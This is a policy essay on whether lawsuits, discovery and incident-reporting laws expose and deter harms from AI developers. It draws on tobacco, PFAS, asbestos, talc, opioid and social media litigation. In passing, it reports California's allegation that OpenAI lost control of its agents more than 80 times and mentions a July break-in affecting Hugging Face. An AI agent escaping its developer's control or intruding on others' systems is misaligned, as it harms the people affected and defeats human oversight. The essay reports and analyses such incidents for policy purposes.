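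The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no clear power over cigarettes at the time. It claimed authority in 1996, lost in the Supreme Court in 2000, and got the power from Congress in 2009. The Federal Trade Commission could demand records about cigarette advertising, but no agency had the job of reviewing the industry's health research. In their own suits, other states used the documents that Minnesota's lawyers had selected, and the settlements that followed led to the release of about 70 million pages, according to *Open doorway to truth*. Discovery can also take decades to work. Smokers had been suing since 1954, but their suits produced almost no internal documents for the first 25 years or so.

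In the second case the regulator already had a right to the information. PFAS are long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans, fabrics and firefighting foam. DuPont used one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. A landowner whose property the company had contaminated sued in 1998, and his lawyer, Robert Bilott, got hold of its files. Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, analysed 39 documents that Bilott collected through discovery:

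- In 1961, DuPont's chief of toxicology reported that Teflon materials enlarged rats' livers at low doses.
- By 1970, the company's laboratory had found PFOA "highly toxic when inhaled".
- Around 1980, two of eight babies born to exposed workers had birth defects. DuPont moved women away from the chemical but told employees it knew of no evidence that PFOA caused birth defects.
- In 1991, DuPont maintained that it had no need to notify the EPA.

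The collection is small, and a lawyer who was suing DuPont compiled it, so it may not give a balanced picture of the company's research. But the EPA found enough to bring its own case in 2004. Seven of the eight counts it settled the next year concerned the duty to report substantial risks, according to WaterWorld's *DuPont to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA case over Teflon chemical*. DuPont paid a $10.25 million penalty, the largest civil administrative penalty the EPA had obtained up to that time, and promised $6.25 million for environmental projects. The settlement's $16.5 million total was less than 2% of a year's revenue from PFOA products.

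The settlement of another lawsuit paid for a panel of scientists, who linked PFOA to kidney cancer, testicular cancer and other diseases. DuPont later paid $670.7 million to more than 3,500 people, about 65 times the penalty. The EPA also tightened its limits as the science developed. In 2002 DuPont had to provide clean water to the plant's neighbours if theirs contained more than 150 parts per billion of PFOA, and by 2017 the threshold was 0.07 parts per billion, according to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*.

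The social media cases were much quicker. School districts, families and states sued Meta, YouTube and others for designing products to hook children. The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) describes what the suits had uncovered by January. A Meta researcher had allegedly told a colleague that Instagram "is a drug". In a 2016 email about live video, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that telling parents about their teenagers' videos would probably ruin the product. According to the plaintiffs, Meta's researchers found that 3.1% of Facebook users had severe problems with their use and another 55% had mild ones, but the company published only the first figure. YouTube called a slide about its slow detection of underage accounts "cherry-picked", which is a fair concern about any document an opposing lawyer selects.

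On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user, a day after a New Mexico jury decided against Meta (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The trial judge upheld the $6 million award, and Meta appealed in July (AP, 2026). In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. The settlement's changes include daily time limits for children and no notifications during school hours (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The settlement ended the states' trial before Zuckerberg could testify.

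No federal agency reviews the design of social media products, but state attorneys general can demand documents when they investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. Several did so here after newspapers reported on Meta's internal research in 2021. Those reports drew on files an employee had leaked, so a whistleblower brought the research to light before regulators or courts did.

### What suits against AI companies have produced

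Discovery in AI cases has so far revealed more about data and management than about dangerous models. In copyright suits, authors learned that Meta had downloaded books from pirate libraries and that Anthropic had copied more than seven million pirated books. A federal court ordered OpenAI to give the *New York Times* and other plaintiffs a sample of 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Such a sample could show how often a model gives dangerous answers, but these plaintiffs wanted it as evidence of copying. The public cannot read it. In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the company's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had to testify about a long memo he had written to the board about the chief executive's conduct.

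The states' suits against OpenAI could reveal more about safety, but they are only months old. According to California, OpenAI itself told state officials about the more than 80 occasions on which it allegedly lost control of its agents, so that allegation did not depend on discovery. Most of what the public knows about the July break-in comes from statements by OpenAI and the victim, Hugging Face. Hugging Face has not sued, so none of this information comes from discovery in a suit of its own.

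### What stays hidden

Discovery usually comes after someone has suffered harm, and the documents it produces may stay secret. *How secrecy in U.S. courts hobbles regulators* (Spector, Dowdell and Lesser, 2020) found 55 large federal product cases in which judges had sealed health and safety information. Only three of the protective orders expressly let the parties share documents with regulators.

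One example is the faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars, which eventually accounted for 124 deaths. The parents of Brooke Melton, who died in 2010, sued the company and got documents showing that in 2005 an engineer had suggested a fix costing less than a dollar per car. A protective order kept the documents from the road safety agency. After the family settled for $5 million in 2013, GM recalled about 600,000 cars. The family's lawyer then deliberately broke the order and sent evidence to the agency, and the recall grew to 2.6 million cars.

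A protective order cannot stop an agency from issuing a subpoena, as companies' lawyers point out, but the agency has to know that there is something to ask for. Sometimes the lawsuits themselves are enough of a clue. A father whose daughter had died in a Yamaha off-road vehicle used a law library to find more than a dozen suits over similar accidents and sent them to the consumer safety agency. The agency subpoenaed Yamaha's litigation files, and the company agreed to repair more than 100,000 vehicles.

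AI developers will have good reasons for some secrecy. Their files contain model weights, training methods and instructions for getting around safeguards, and publishing these could help competitors or criminals. A judge can let experts examine the files under strict conditions, but then the public learns only what comes out at trial.

Fear of discovery can also affect what a company writes down or investigates. AP reported from the Minnesota trial that in 1969 the research director of R.J. Reynolds told the company's lawyers it would remove research reports from its files if its defence required it. The evidence that day did not show that it had done so. Never doing the research is safer still for the company. In a later essay, Wagner notes that makers of chemical products gain nothing from studying long-term hazards after a sale and may incur liability if they find one. In *Commons Ignorance*,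 Wagner (2004) criticises environmental regulation on similar grounds, because companies that look for harm may face more rules.

A duty to test and keep records can reduce this problem. An AI developer that must assess its model before release cannot safely remain ignorant of the model's risks, and a victim's lawyer can later request the assessment.

### Reporting duties compared with discovery

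California requires incident reports under SB 53, and New York does so under the RAISE Act, whose requirements take effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares both laws with the EU's AI Act and with discovery.

| Channel | Timing | Scope | Audience | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
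| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents | New York's Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The AI Office and national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Discovery | Often years after the harm | Anything relevant to the claim that is not privileged | The other side, and sometimes the public | Court sanctions, which can include losing the case |

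SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on new models when they release them, and regularly give the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The public cannot request incident reports under the state's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries of these reports from 2027.

Reports can reach officials in time to prevent a second accident, while evidence from discovery seldom does. But the company decides what goes into its reports, within definitions that may not fit what happened. Carmakers reported similar ignition failures to the road safety agency under different headings, such as "engine and engine cooling" or "electrical", which helped hide the pattern. Through discovery, plaintiffs can obtain the emails in which staff argued about whether to report at all.

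A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but only up to $1 million per violation in California. For years, DuPont failed to report what it knew despite the threat of criminal penalties, so a small fine is unlikely to make AI developers report what they know unless inspectors can check their records.

### How to tell which reveals more

*Discovery and the Social Benefits of Private Litigation* (2018) argues that the social benefits of private lawsuits are very hard to measure and that commentators fall back on their prior beliefs. Famous cases can't settle the question, because people forget the lawsuits that uncovered nothing. A fairer test would start with a list of AI incidents, including near misses, and record when the developer knew of each one, who found out next, and whether they found out through a report, an inspection, a leak or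 a lawsuit.

California's suit against OpenAI could supply some of this evidence. If discovery turns up incidents that OpenAI should have reported but didn't, or risk assessments that contradict the summaries it sent, officials are missing important information despite the reporting duty. If the files contain little beyond what OpenAI already told officials, lawsuits add less than Wagner's argument suggests, at least for a company under this much scrutiny. Someone would have to compare the incident reports with the discovery documents, and much of both will probably be confidential. The judge could make the comparison possible by letting the state's AI safety officials see what OpenAI hands over.

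## Slow, widespread and untraceable harms

Lawsuits eventually exposed what the makers of asbestos and cigarettes had known about the dangers, but by then millions of people had breathed in the dust or smoke for decades. An AI product could also cause harm slowly. A chatbot might harm children's development, or a coding model might leave the same security flaw in thousands of programs, where nobody exploits it for ten years.

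### Asbestos

Manufacturers put asbestos, a fire-resistant fibrous mineral, in insulation, roofing, floor tiles and brakes. Doctors recognised as early as 1900 that it caused asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, according to *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. By 1960 researchers had established that it also causes mesothelioma, a cancer that typically kills within two years of diagnosis. American consumption of asbestos kept growing until 1973.

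That year, a worker's suit against asbestos manufacturers succeeded on appeal for the first time. Clarence Borel had installed insulation, mostly in Texas, since 1936. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his colleagues believed it dissolved in the lungs. Doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis in January 1969. He sued eleven manufacturers that October and died before the trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, Judge Wisdom (1973) upheld the jury's verdict for Borel's widow.

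The opinion reviews what the companies could have known. Specialists universally accepted the danger by the mid-1930s. A 1945 survey of Navy shipyards concluded that insulation work was relatively safe, but 95% of the workers examined had done the job for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. In the 1960s, researchers examined 1,522 insulation workers around New York and found signs of the disease in almost half, and in over 90% of those with more than forty years' experience. During Borel's career, no manufacturer warned insulation workers or tested how its products affected them. A few weeks of testing before an AI model's release could miss a slow harm just as the shipyard survey did.

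Borel had used many companies' products, and nobody could tell which exposure had made him ill. Because every exposure adds to the damage, the court let the jury find that each company had caused part of the injury, and it made the companies jointly liable. It also held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and required them to test what they sold. The jury set total damages at $79,436.

When the trust for victims of Johns-Manville, the asbestos manufacturer that went bankrupt in 1982, opened in 1988, its planners expected 83,000 to 100,000 claims over its lifetime. It received more than 100,000 in the first year and almost 692,000 by September 2005, as its chief financial officer told the Senate (Lederer (2005), in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*). The trust cut its payments from 100% of a claim's value to 10%, and later to 5%. Its 2002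 schedule valued a mesothelioma claim at $350,000, so at 5% a dying worker would get $17,500. One early forecaster had predicted 45,000 claims, but warned that the number could exceed 600,000 if people with only slight changes on their X-rays also claimed. Anyone setting up a fund for AI victims would need a similar forecast but have much less to base it on.

*Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005), a study for the research institute RAND, reports that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002, against at least 8,400 companies and other organisations. Businesses and insurers had spent more than $70 billion. Claimants received 42 cents of each dollar, while 31 cents went on defence costs and 27 cents on the claimants' own lawyers and related expenses. About 90% of new claims were for conditions other than cancer,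 and many of these claimants could still live normally. Their claims used up money that people with cancer would need later. At least 73 defendants had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004, and in 2011 the US Government Accountability Office put the number at about 100.

The threat of damages did little to make the original manufacturers careful, partly because the damages were so far off. If a precaution in 1940 would have prevented a $100,000 claim in 1970, avoiding that claim was worth about $23,000 to the company in 1940 at an interest rate of 5%, and only $5,700 at 10%. It may have been worth nothing to a manager who expected to retire before 1970. Many of the later suits targeted companies with only a slight connection to asbestos, and Carroll and colleagues argue that if business leaders think lawsuits have little to do with how they behave, the threat of being sued gives them no reason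 to behave better.

### Johnson & Johnson's talc bankruptcies

Johns-Manville went bankrupt with debts it could not pay. Johnson & Johnson, which is far richer, tried to use bankruptcy to settle claims that asbestos in its talcum powder had caused cancer. The company denies that its talc caused cancer.

In 2021 a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary facing more than 38,000 talc suits used the Texas Two-Step manoeuvre, which the Congressional Research Service's *Third Circuit Dismisses Johnson & Johnson Bankruptcy and Novel Mass-Tort Approach* (2023) explains. Texas law lets a company divide itself in two. One new company takes the valuable business and the other takes the lawsuits, then files for bankruptcy, which immediately halts the suits against it. The company that took the talc suits, LTL, also received the right to draw at least $61.5 billion from its parent and its sister company to pay claims.

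A federal appeals court threw out the bankruptcy in January 2023 because a company with $61.5 billion behind it was not in financial distress. The court acknowledged the "apparent irony" that the more money a parent promises a subsidiary, the weaker the subsidiary's case for bankruptcy. A parent that had promised victims nothing might have done better.

A second attempt failed too. In the third, a subsidiary, Red River Talc, offered about $9 billion for some 90,000 claims and needed 75% of claimants to vote for its plan. According to ABI, an association of bankruptcy professionals, a Houston judge found in March 2025 that at least half of the votes could not count, often because lawyers had voted without their clients' authority. The plan would also have protected hundreds of other companies, including shops that had sold the powder, even from claimants who voted against the plan.

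Bankruptcy has one advantage for slow harms. Since 1994, section 524(g) of the bankruptcy code has let an asbestos company transfer its present and future claims to a trust, which must keep money for people who are not yet ill. Ordinary settlements mostly pay those who have already sued. For this reason, the lawyer representing future talc claimants asked the Houston judge to reconsider the J&J bankruptcy plan, but the judge refused (Bloomberg Law, *Future Claims Rep for J&J Loses Bid to Revive Bankruptcy Plan*, 2025).

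In July 2026 Johnson & Johnson offered $5.5 billion to settle about 76,000 talc claims outside bankruptcy, if at least 95% of claimants join (CBS News, *Johnson & Johnson offers $5.5 billion to settle talc lawsuits*). That is about $72,000 per claim before legal fees, compared with about $100,000 under the Red River plan. The claimants' position had weakened a week earlier, when a federal judge ordered them to show why their claims should survive given that their witnesses could not directly link the powder to their cancers (Chapman 2026, *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement*).

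### Tobacco

Researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in 1950, and smokers began to sue in 1954. For the next 40 years, no cigarette company paid any of them damages.

In the early suits, the tobacco companies disputed the science and argued that they could not have foreseen the harm. The American Law Institute's 1965 summary of tort law, which many courts followed, helped them by stating that good tobacco is not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking may be harmful. Congress required warnings on cigarette packs from 1966, which allowed the companies to also argue that smokers had knowingly accepted the risk. The companies refused to settle and contested every step, so a single smoker's case usually cost the smoker's lawyers more than they could hope to win.

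The case of Rose Cipollone, who died of lung cancer in 1984, shows how these defences worked together. In 1988 a New Jersey jury blamed her for 80% of her injury but awarded her husband $400,000, the first such award against a cigarette company. An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court let some of the family's claims continue but held that the federal labelling law preempted claims that the warnings after 1969 were inadequate. The family's lawyers then dropped the case.

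Tobacco litigation changed in 1994, when Mississippi sued cigarette companies for the cost of treating poor smokers. Because the plaintiff was a state, the companies could not argue that it had chosen to smoke. The state could also use statistics to prove causation. Nobody can be certain that smoking caused a particular man's cancer, but a state can estimate fairly well how much smoking adds to its hospital bills. Other states followed. Law firms paid the costs of the lawsuits in return for a share of any winnings, and the companies' internal documents were becoming public.

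Four states settled separately for about $40 billion. In November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette companies, on these terms:

- The companies would pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and continue to pay after that, with adjustments for inflation and the number of cigarettes sold.
- They would stop using cartoons, billboards and branded merchandise to advertise cigarettes, and would not target children.
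- They would close three industry organisations, including the Tobacco Institute, and pay for a foundation to discourage smoking.
- The states gave up their past and future claims for health costs, but individual smokers could still sue.

The companies raised prices by about 45 cents a pack almost immediately. Because the payments depend on current sales, the settlement works much like a tax on later smokers. Higher prices reduce smoking, so the settlement probably saved lives, but it did not make the shareholders who had profited in the 1960s pay for the harm. The states also gained an interest in the companies' survival, and they spent most of the money on things other than preventing smoking.

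### Would regulators have acted sooner?

Supporters of regulation can argue that a competent agency would have acted before the victims died. The table compares what American regulators and courts did.

| | Asbestos | Cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence of danger | Mid-1930s | 1950 |
| First national safety requirement | Limit on workplace dust, 1971 | Warning on packs, 1966 |
| First lasting success in court | *Borel*, 1973 | State settlements, 1997–98 |
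| Ban or broad regulatory power | Ban on the last type in use, 2024 | FDA authority, 2009 |

Regulators acted first in both cases, but their early measures were weak. Britain is a better example in favor of regulation. Starting in 1931, it required asbestos factories to control dust, four decades before the United States had a national limit. But those rules covered factories and generally did not protect people like Borel, who worked with the finished product.

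The EPA tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989. The federal appeals court that had decided *Borel* struck down most of the ban in 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. Congress removed that requirement in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the last type of asbestos that American industry still used. The Trump administration said in 2025 that it would reconsider the ban but dropped the plan within weeks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*.

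The asbestos ban is still in force. On 19 November 2026 the same court dismissed every challenge to it without deciding whether it was lawful (Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*). Industry groups had argued that the ban went too far, while a union and health groups wanted it to go further, but the court dismissed their challenges because none had properly shown that the ban injured their members. Old asbestos, such as insulation already in buildings, remains unregulated (Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). Other bans may not last. In September the court vacated the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent (Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). At a hearing in June, a government lawyer had said it was unclear when the EPA could ever ban a chemical if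 it couldn't ban asbestos (ADAO (2026)).

American use of asbestos had fallen by more than 99% from its 1973 peak by the time the ban came. Workplace rules and the fear of lawsuits both contributed, and their effects are hard to separate. Liability failed to prevent the first generation of injuries, but it probably helped get asbestos out of products during the 33 years when the EPA had no general ban.

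When Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972, it excluded tobacco from the agency's powers. The cigarette warning label, the one early safety measure, also made it harder for smokers to win in court. A weak federal AI law could have the same effect if it required developers to publish a warning and displaced state claims about the same danger.

This record undermines the claim that regulators would have acted sooner, at least for products that already have rich manufacturers and many customers. It is weaker evidence against requiring approval before sale. The EPA had to justify taking asbestos away from companies already using it, whereas a developer seeking a licence for a new model would have to justify releasing it. But a licensing agency might have approved asbestos too, since insulation workers could look healthy for their first ten years on the job.

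### Harms without an individual victim

Some harms from AI would leave no one with even the evidence Borel had to bring to court: a diagnosis and a list of the products he had used.

| Harm | Example | Where an ordinary claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged public information | Fake news reports become so common that people ignore a true flood warning | Identifiable injury, causation |
| Correlated errors | Every lender uses the same model and refuses the same applicants | Duty, economic loss |
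| Labour displacement | Clients replace a translator with a chatbot | Duty, economic loss |

Someone falsely accused of a crime by a chatbot may be able to sue for defamation. But if AI-generated reports gradually make people less willing to believe the news, everyone suffers the same small loss, and courts generally refuse to hear complaints that everyone shares. If that distrust leads someone to ignore a true flood warning and their house floods, they have a definite injury, but they could hardly prove which of the thousands of fake reports they had seen made them ignore it.

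Establishing that the developer owed a duty of care is also a problem. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. A court might treat an AI developer differently because its model generates the answer, but the court would still have to weigh any new duty against freedom of speech.

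Correlated errors can do serious harm even if each decision looks reasonable. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. The chance that all ten refuse a given good applicant is one in ten billion if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they all use the same model. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, and lenders generally have no duty of care to approve a loan. Discrimination law helps only if the errors fall on a protected group.

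The applicant could sue the model's developer, but the economic loss rule usually bars people from recovering in negligence for financial losses unless they also suffered injury or property damage. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses sued for the income they lost after a leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims because it saw no sensible way to limit which of these losses could be recovered. The same rule could protect a developer if many investment funds used its model, sold the same shares at once and crashed the market. Ramakrishnan's broader duty of care would help only the victims of models that behave much like human wrongdoers.

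The translator has the weakest claim. Even if she could prove that one chatbot took all her clients, she would lose, because winning customers by offering something cheaper is lawful competition. Courts could not easily change this for AI without also making online shops pay the high-street shops they replace. If governments want to compensate displaced workers, they will have to use taxes, unemployment insurance or retraining rather than tort law.

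### Market-share liability

Courts have sometimes changed the rules when plaintiffs could not provide the usual proof. From the 1940s to 1971, doctors gave many pregnant women DES, a synthetic hormone meant to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few daughters could find out which one had made their mothers' pills.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a woman sue over pills her mother had taken, without identifying the manufacturer, as long as she sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company had to pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. A company with 20% of sales would pay about 20% of the damages in each case, so over many cases its payments would roughly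 equal the harm its own pills caused.

Market-share liability works for the pills because they were practically identical. Other courts have refused to apply it to asbestos products because some were much more dangerous than others, and AI models differ at least as much. Suppose two developers have equal shares of the market, and criminals use each developer's model to commit untraceable fraud costing victims 100. One developer could spend 60 on safeguards that would prevent 90 of the fraud its model enables. If victims could trace the fraud, the safeguards would save the developer 90 in damages, so it would add them. Under market-share liability, the safeguards would reduce total damages from 200 to 110 and the developer's half from 100 to 55. The developer would save only 45, less than the safeguards cost, so it would leave them out. With ten equal developers, it would save only 9.

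Market-share liability gives companies a good reason to sell less of a uniformly dangerous product, but too little reason to make their own version safer. A court could weight the shares by how dangerous each model is, if it could measure that. Requiring developers to keep records that link harmful output to a model would address untraceability more directly, though it would not work for copies of open-weight models that criminals run themselves.

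### Public nuisance and the opioid cases

A government can bring a public nuisance claim without linking each injury to a particular company's product. Thousands of American cities and counties brought such claims against companies that made, distributed or sold opioid painkillers. They asked for money to reduce the damage, for example by paying for addiction treatment.

Nuisance claims over opioids have produced large settlements but have a mixed record on appeal. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for its part in the state's opioid crisis. The state's supreme court reversed the decision in 2021, holding that nuisance law does not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. In 2024 Ohio's supreme court held that a state product liability statute barred similar claims, which undermined a $650 million award against three pharmacy chains. By then,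 Johnson & Johnson and the three largest drug distributors had agreed to pay up to $26 billion to settle claims across the country. A company facing thousands of suits may prefer to settle even if it would probably win many of them.

California's nuisance suit against OpenAI avoids part of the Oklahoma objection because it challenges the company's testing rather than the sale of a product. A suit claiming that a chatbot has damaged public information would face that objection, as well as the constitutional protection of speech. Private victims usually cannot sue for public nuisance unless they suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else. Hugging Face could probably meet that condition, but an ordinary reader of fake news could not.

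### Class actions and attorneys general

Class actions help when many people each lose too little to sue alone. If an AI shopping agent overcharges ten million people by $30 each, no lawyer will take one customer's case, but the group has lost $300 million. But class members must have similar injuries with a similar cause. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who alleged discrimination, because thousands of managers had decided their pay and promotions.

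Correlated AI errors may be easier to litigate in this respect, because a single model made or shaped all the decisions. In 2025 a federal judge let an age discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, proceed as a nationwide collective action, which is similar to a class action. Workday denies the claims.

The people in a class must also have suffered a concrete harm. The credit bureau TransUnion wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses. The errors in the other 6,332 people's files could have hurt them but had not yet done so. Many people misjudged by an AI system would be in the same position. Customers may also have agreed in the terms of service to use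 private arbitration instead of class actions.

State attorneys general avoid most of these obstacles. Under many consumer protection laws, they can seek penalties for deceptive conduct without proving that anyone was injured, and a user's agreement to arbitrate does not bind the state. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million, or $1,250 per violation, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. An appeals court reduced the total to about $302 million. A state could seek similar penalties from an AI company that repeatedly misled the public about its models' safety, even if the consequences were hard to trace. But the law has to forbid the conduct, and an elected official has to choose to bring the case.

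## Effects on innovation and product safety

Business groups argue that lawsuits stop companies from developing useful products, while others defend lawsuits for making products safer. Both claims could be true. Economists have tested them by studying medical devices, small aircraft and American states that changed their tort law. They have also run a similar test of regulation on French companies.

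### Why theory allows either result

Liability works like a tax on dangerous products, so it makes some of them unprofitable. It also rewards a company for replacing a dangerous product with a safer one.

| Model | Revenue | Expected harm | Profit without liability | Profit with full liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 110 | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Cautious | 100 | 10 | 50 | 40 |

Full liability leads the developer to build the cautious model instead of the fast one it would build without liability. But if nobody knows how to make the cautious model, a liable developer builds nothing. Society is then worse off if the fast model would have brought outsiders benefits worth more than 10.

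Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, reach a similar conclusion about what happens when customers become more worried about a product's dangers. Total innovation is likely to increase if existing products are much less safe than science allows, and to fall if they are already close to that limit. Weil's views on AI suggest that liability could have both effects. It should increase safety research if it gives developers a reason to look for better safeguards, but it might stop them from building very capable systems for some time if, as he believes, nobody yet knows how to make those safe.

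Courts may also treat new products more harshly than old ones. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) describes an experiment in which judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new products with uncertain risks, even when the new products were safer on average.

### Research spending and patents

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Liability costs at the sample average raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, but very high liability costs reduced it. The positive effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were trying to avoid suits over defective designs.

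Viscusi and Moore compared different companies rather than following the same ones through a change in the law. A company that launches many new products may need more insurance because of them, so some of the causation could run the other way. Large manufacturers can also survive a big verdict more easily than start-ups can.

Medical implants show how liability can badly damage innovation. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in the implants. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Implant makers bought only a small share of what these suppliers sold, and many suppliers stopped selling to them.

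*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for other types of implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the rest. American companies cut back much more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. This suggests that the main cause was the shortage of materials rather than a general fear of implants. Valuable patents declined along with marginal ones, but the suppliers' own polymer research did not noticeably fall.

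In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability as long as they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually, starting four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting any benefit from fewer implant failures.

Like DuPont, frontier developers sell a general-purpose product to many industries, and many of their customers are start-ups that could not pay a large judgment. If developers were liable for whatever medical start-ups did with their models, they might refuse to serve those companies. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen, and their study is the best empirical support for Ball's worry that Anthropic would be liable for harm caused by Manus. But DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant safer, whereas a developer largely controls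 how its model behaves. An exemption like the 1998 one would therefore suit AI only if the customer's own work on the product caused the harm.

### What happens during a lawsuit

Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced mass lawsuits. During a suit, the defendant was about 40% less likely in any given year to apply to the FDA to sell a new device of the same type. Its competitors cut back about half as much on that type of device. The suits lasted about seven years on average. Applications returned to their earlier level around the second year after a suit ended, and companies did not cut back on other types of device, even closely related ones.

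Applications recovered when a suit ended, whether it had been long or short, so companies had apparently been waiting for that. Lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a suit, because the other side may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. This is a weakness of liability, because a company may delay a safer design just when it has learned of the danger. AI developers release new models every few months and could hardly hold off for seven years, but their lawyers might still object to a new safeguard that made the old one look careless.

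The device companies continued their research and were more likely to patent safety technology during a suit than before it. Deaths and injuries also made up a smaller share of the problems reported with devices they introduced during or after a suit. However, the reports are weak evidence of greater safety because nobody recorded how many patients used each device.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) blocked many state-law claims against medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020) finds that approvals in high-risk product categories then rose relative to approvals in low-risk ones. Fear of lawsuits had apparently kept some high-risk devices off the market. Whether patients benefited from these devices depends on how well the FDA had reviewed them, which the number of approvals doesn't measure.

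### Accidents after limits on lawsuits

In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers of small aircraft over planes more than 18 years old. Manufacturers could not redesign planes they had sold decades earlier, so any immediate change in the safety of those planes had to come from owners and pilots, who could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer after a crash. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that accidents became less likely once the law covered a plane. Tabarrok puts the fall at 13.6% in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners retired old planes sooner and flew less at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

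Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 working paper describes several checks on its estimate that the drop was about 11%. Planes that turned 18 in later years showed about the same drop as planes already over 18 in 1994. When they pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987, the drop disappeared. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 gave a drop of about 15%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

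The result shows that pilots and owners take more care when they bear more of the cost of an accident. It cannot show whether liability leads manufacturers to design safer planes. That limits the result's relevance to AI, because a developer can still change a model after selling access to it. The RISE Act, for example, would shift the cost of some errors from developers to the doctors and lawyers who use their products. Doctors might check the output more carefully, as the pilots did, but developers would also have less reason to fix the errors.

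Lawsuits can also keep old products in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the aircraft industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and blame them for a 90% fall in sales of new planes. Owners kept flying older planes, which Nelson and Drews estimate raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. High interest rates and fuel prices also hurt sales in the early 1980s, so liability probably wasn't the only cause. Lawsuits could similarly keep human drivers on the road longer if they delayed driverless cars that were safer. This is less of a concern for frontier models, because an older model is usually less capable and so often less dangerous than its replacement.

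Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, studied American states that limited lawsuits between 1981 and 2000. They estimated that these reforms were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths from accidents other than road crashes. This may be because lawsuits raise the price of things that save lives, such as medicines, safety equipment and emergency doctors. But most of the effects shrink or disappear when Rubin and Shepherd allow each state's death rate to follow its own long-term trend.

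| Reform | Deaths, 1981–2000 | Change in death rate, main estimate | Change with state trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on damages for pain and similar losses | 5,242 fewer | −3.5% | −2.2% |
| Stronger evidence required for punitive damages | 11,798 fewer | −2.6% | +0.9% |
| Limits on product liability | 16,841 fewer | −3.8% | +0.1% |
| Limits on interest owed for the time before payment | 9,060 fewer | −4.9% | −1.7% |
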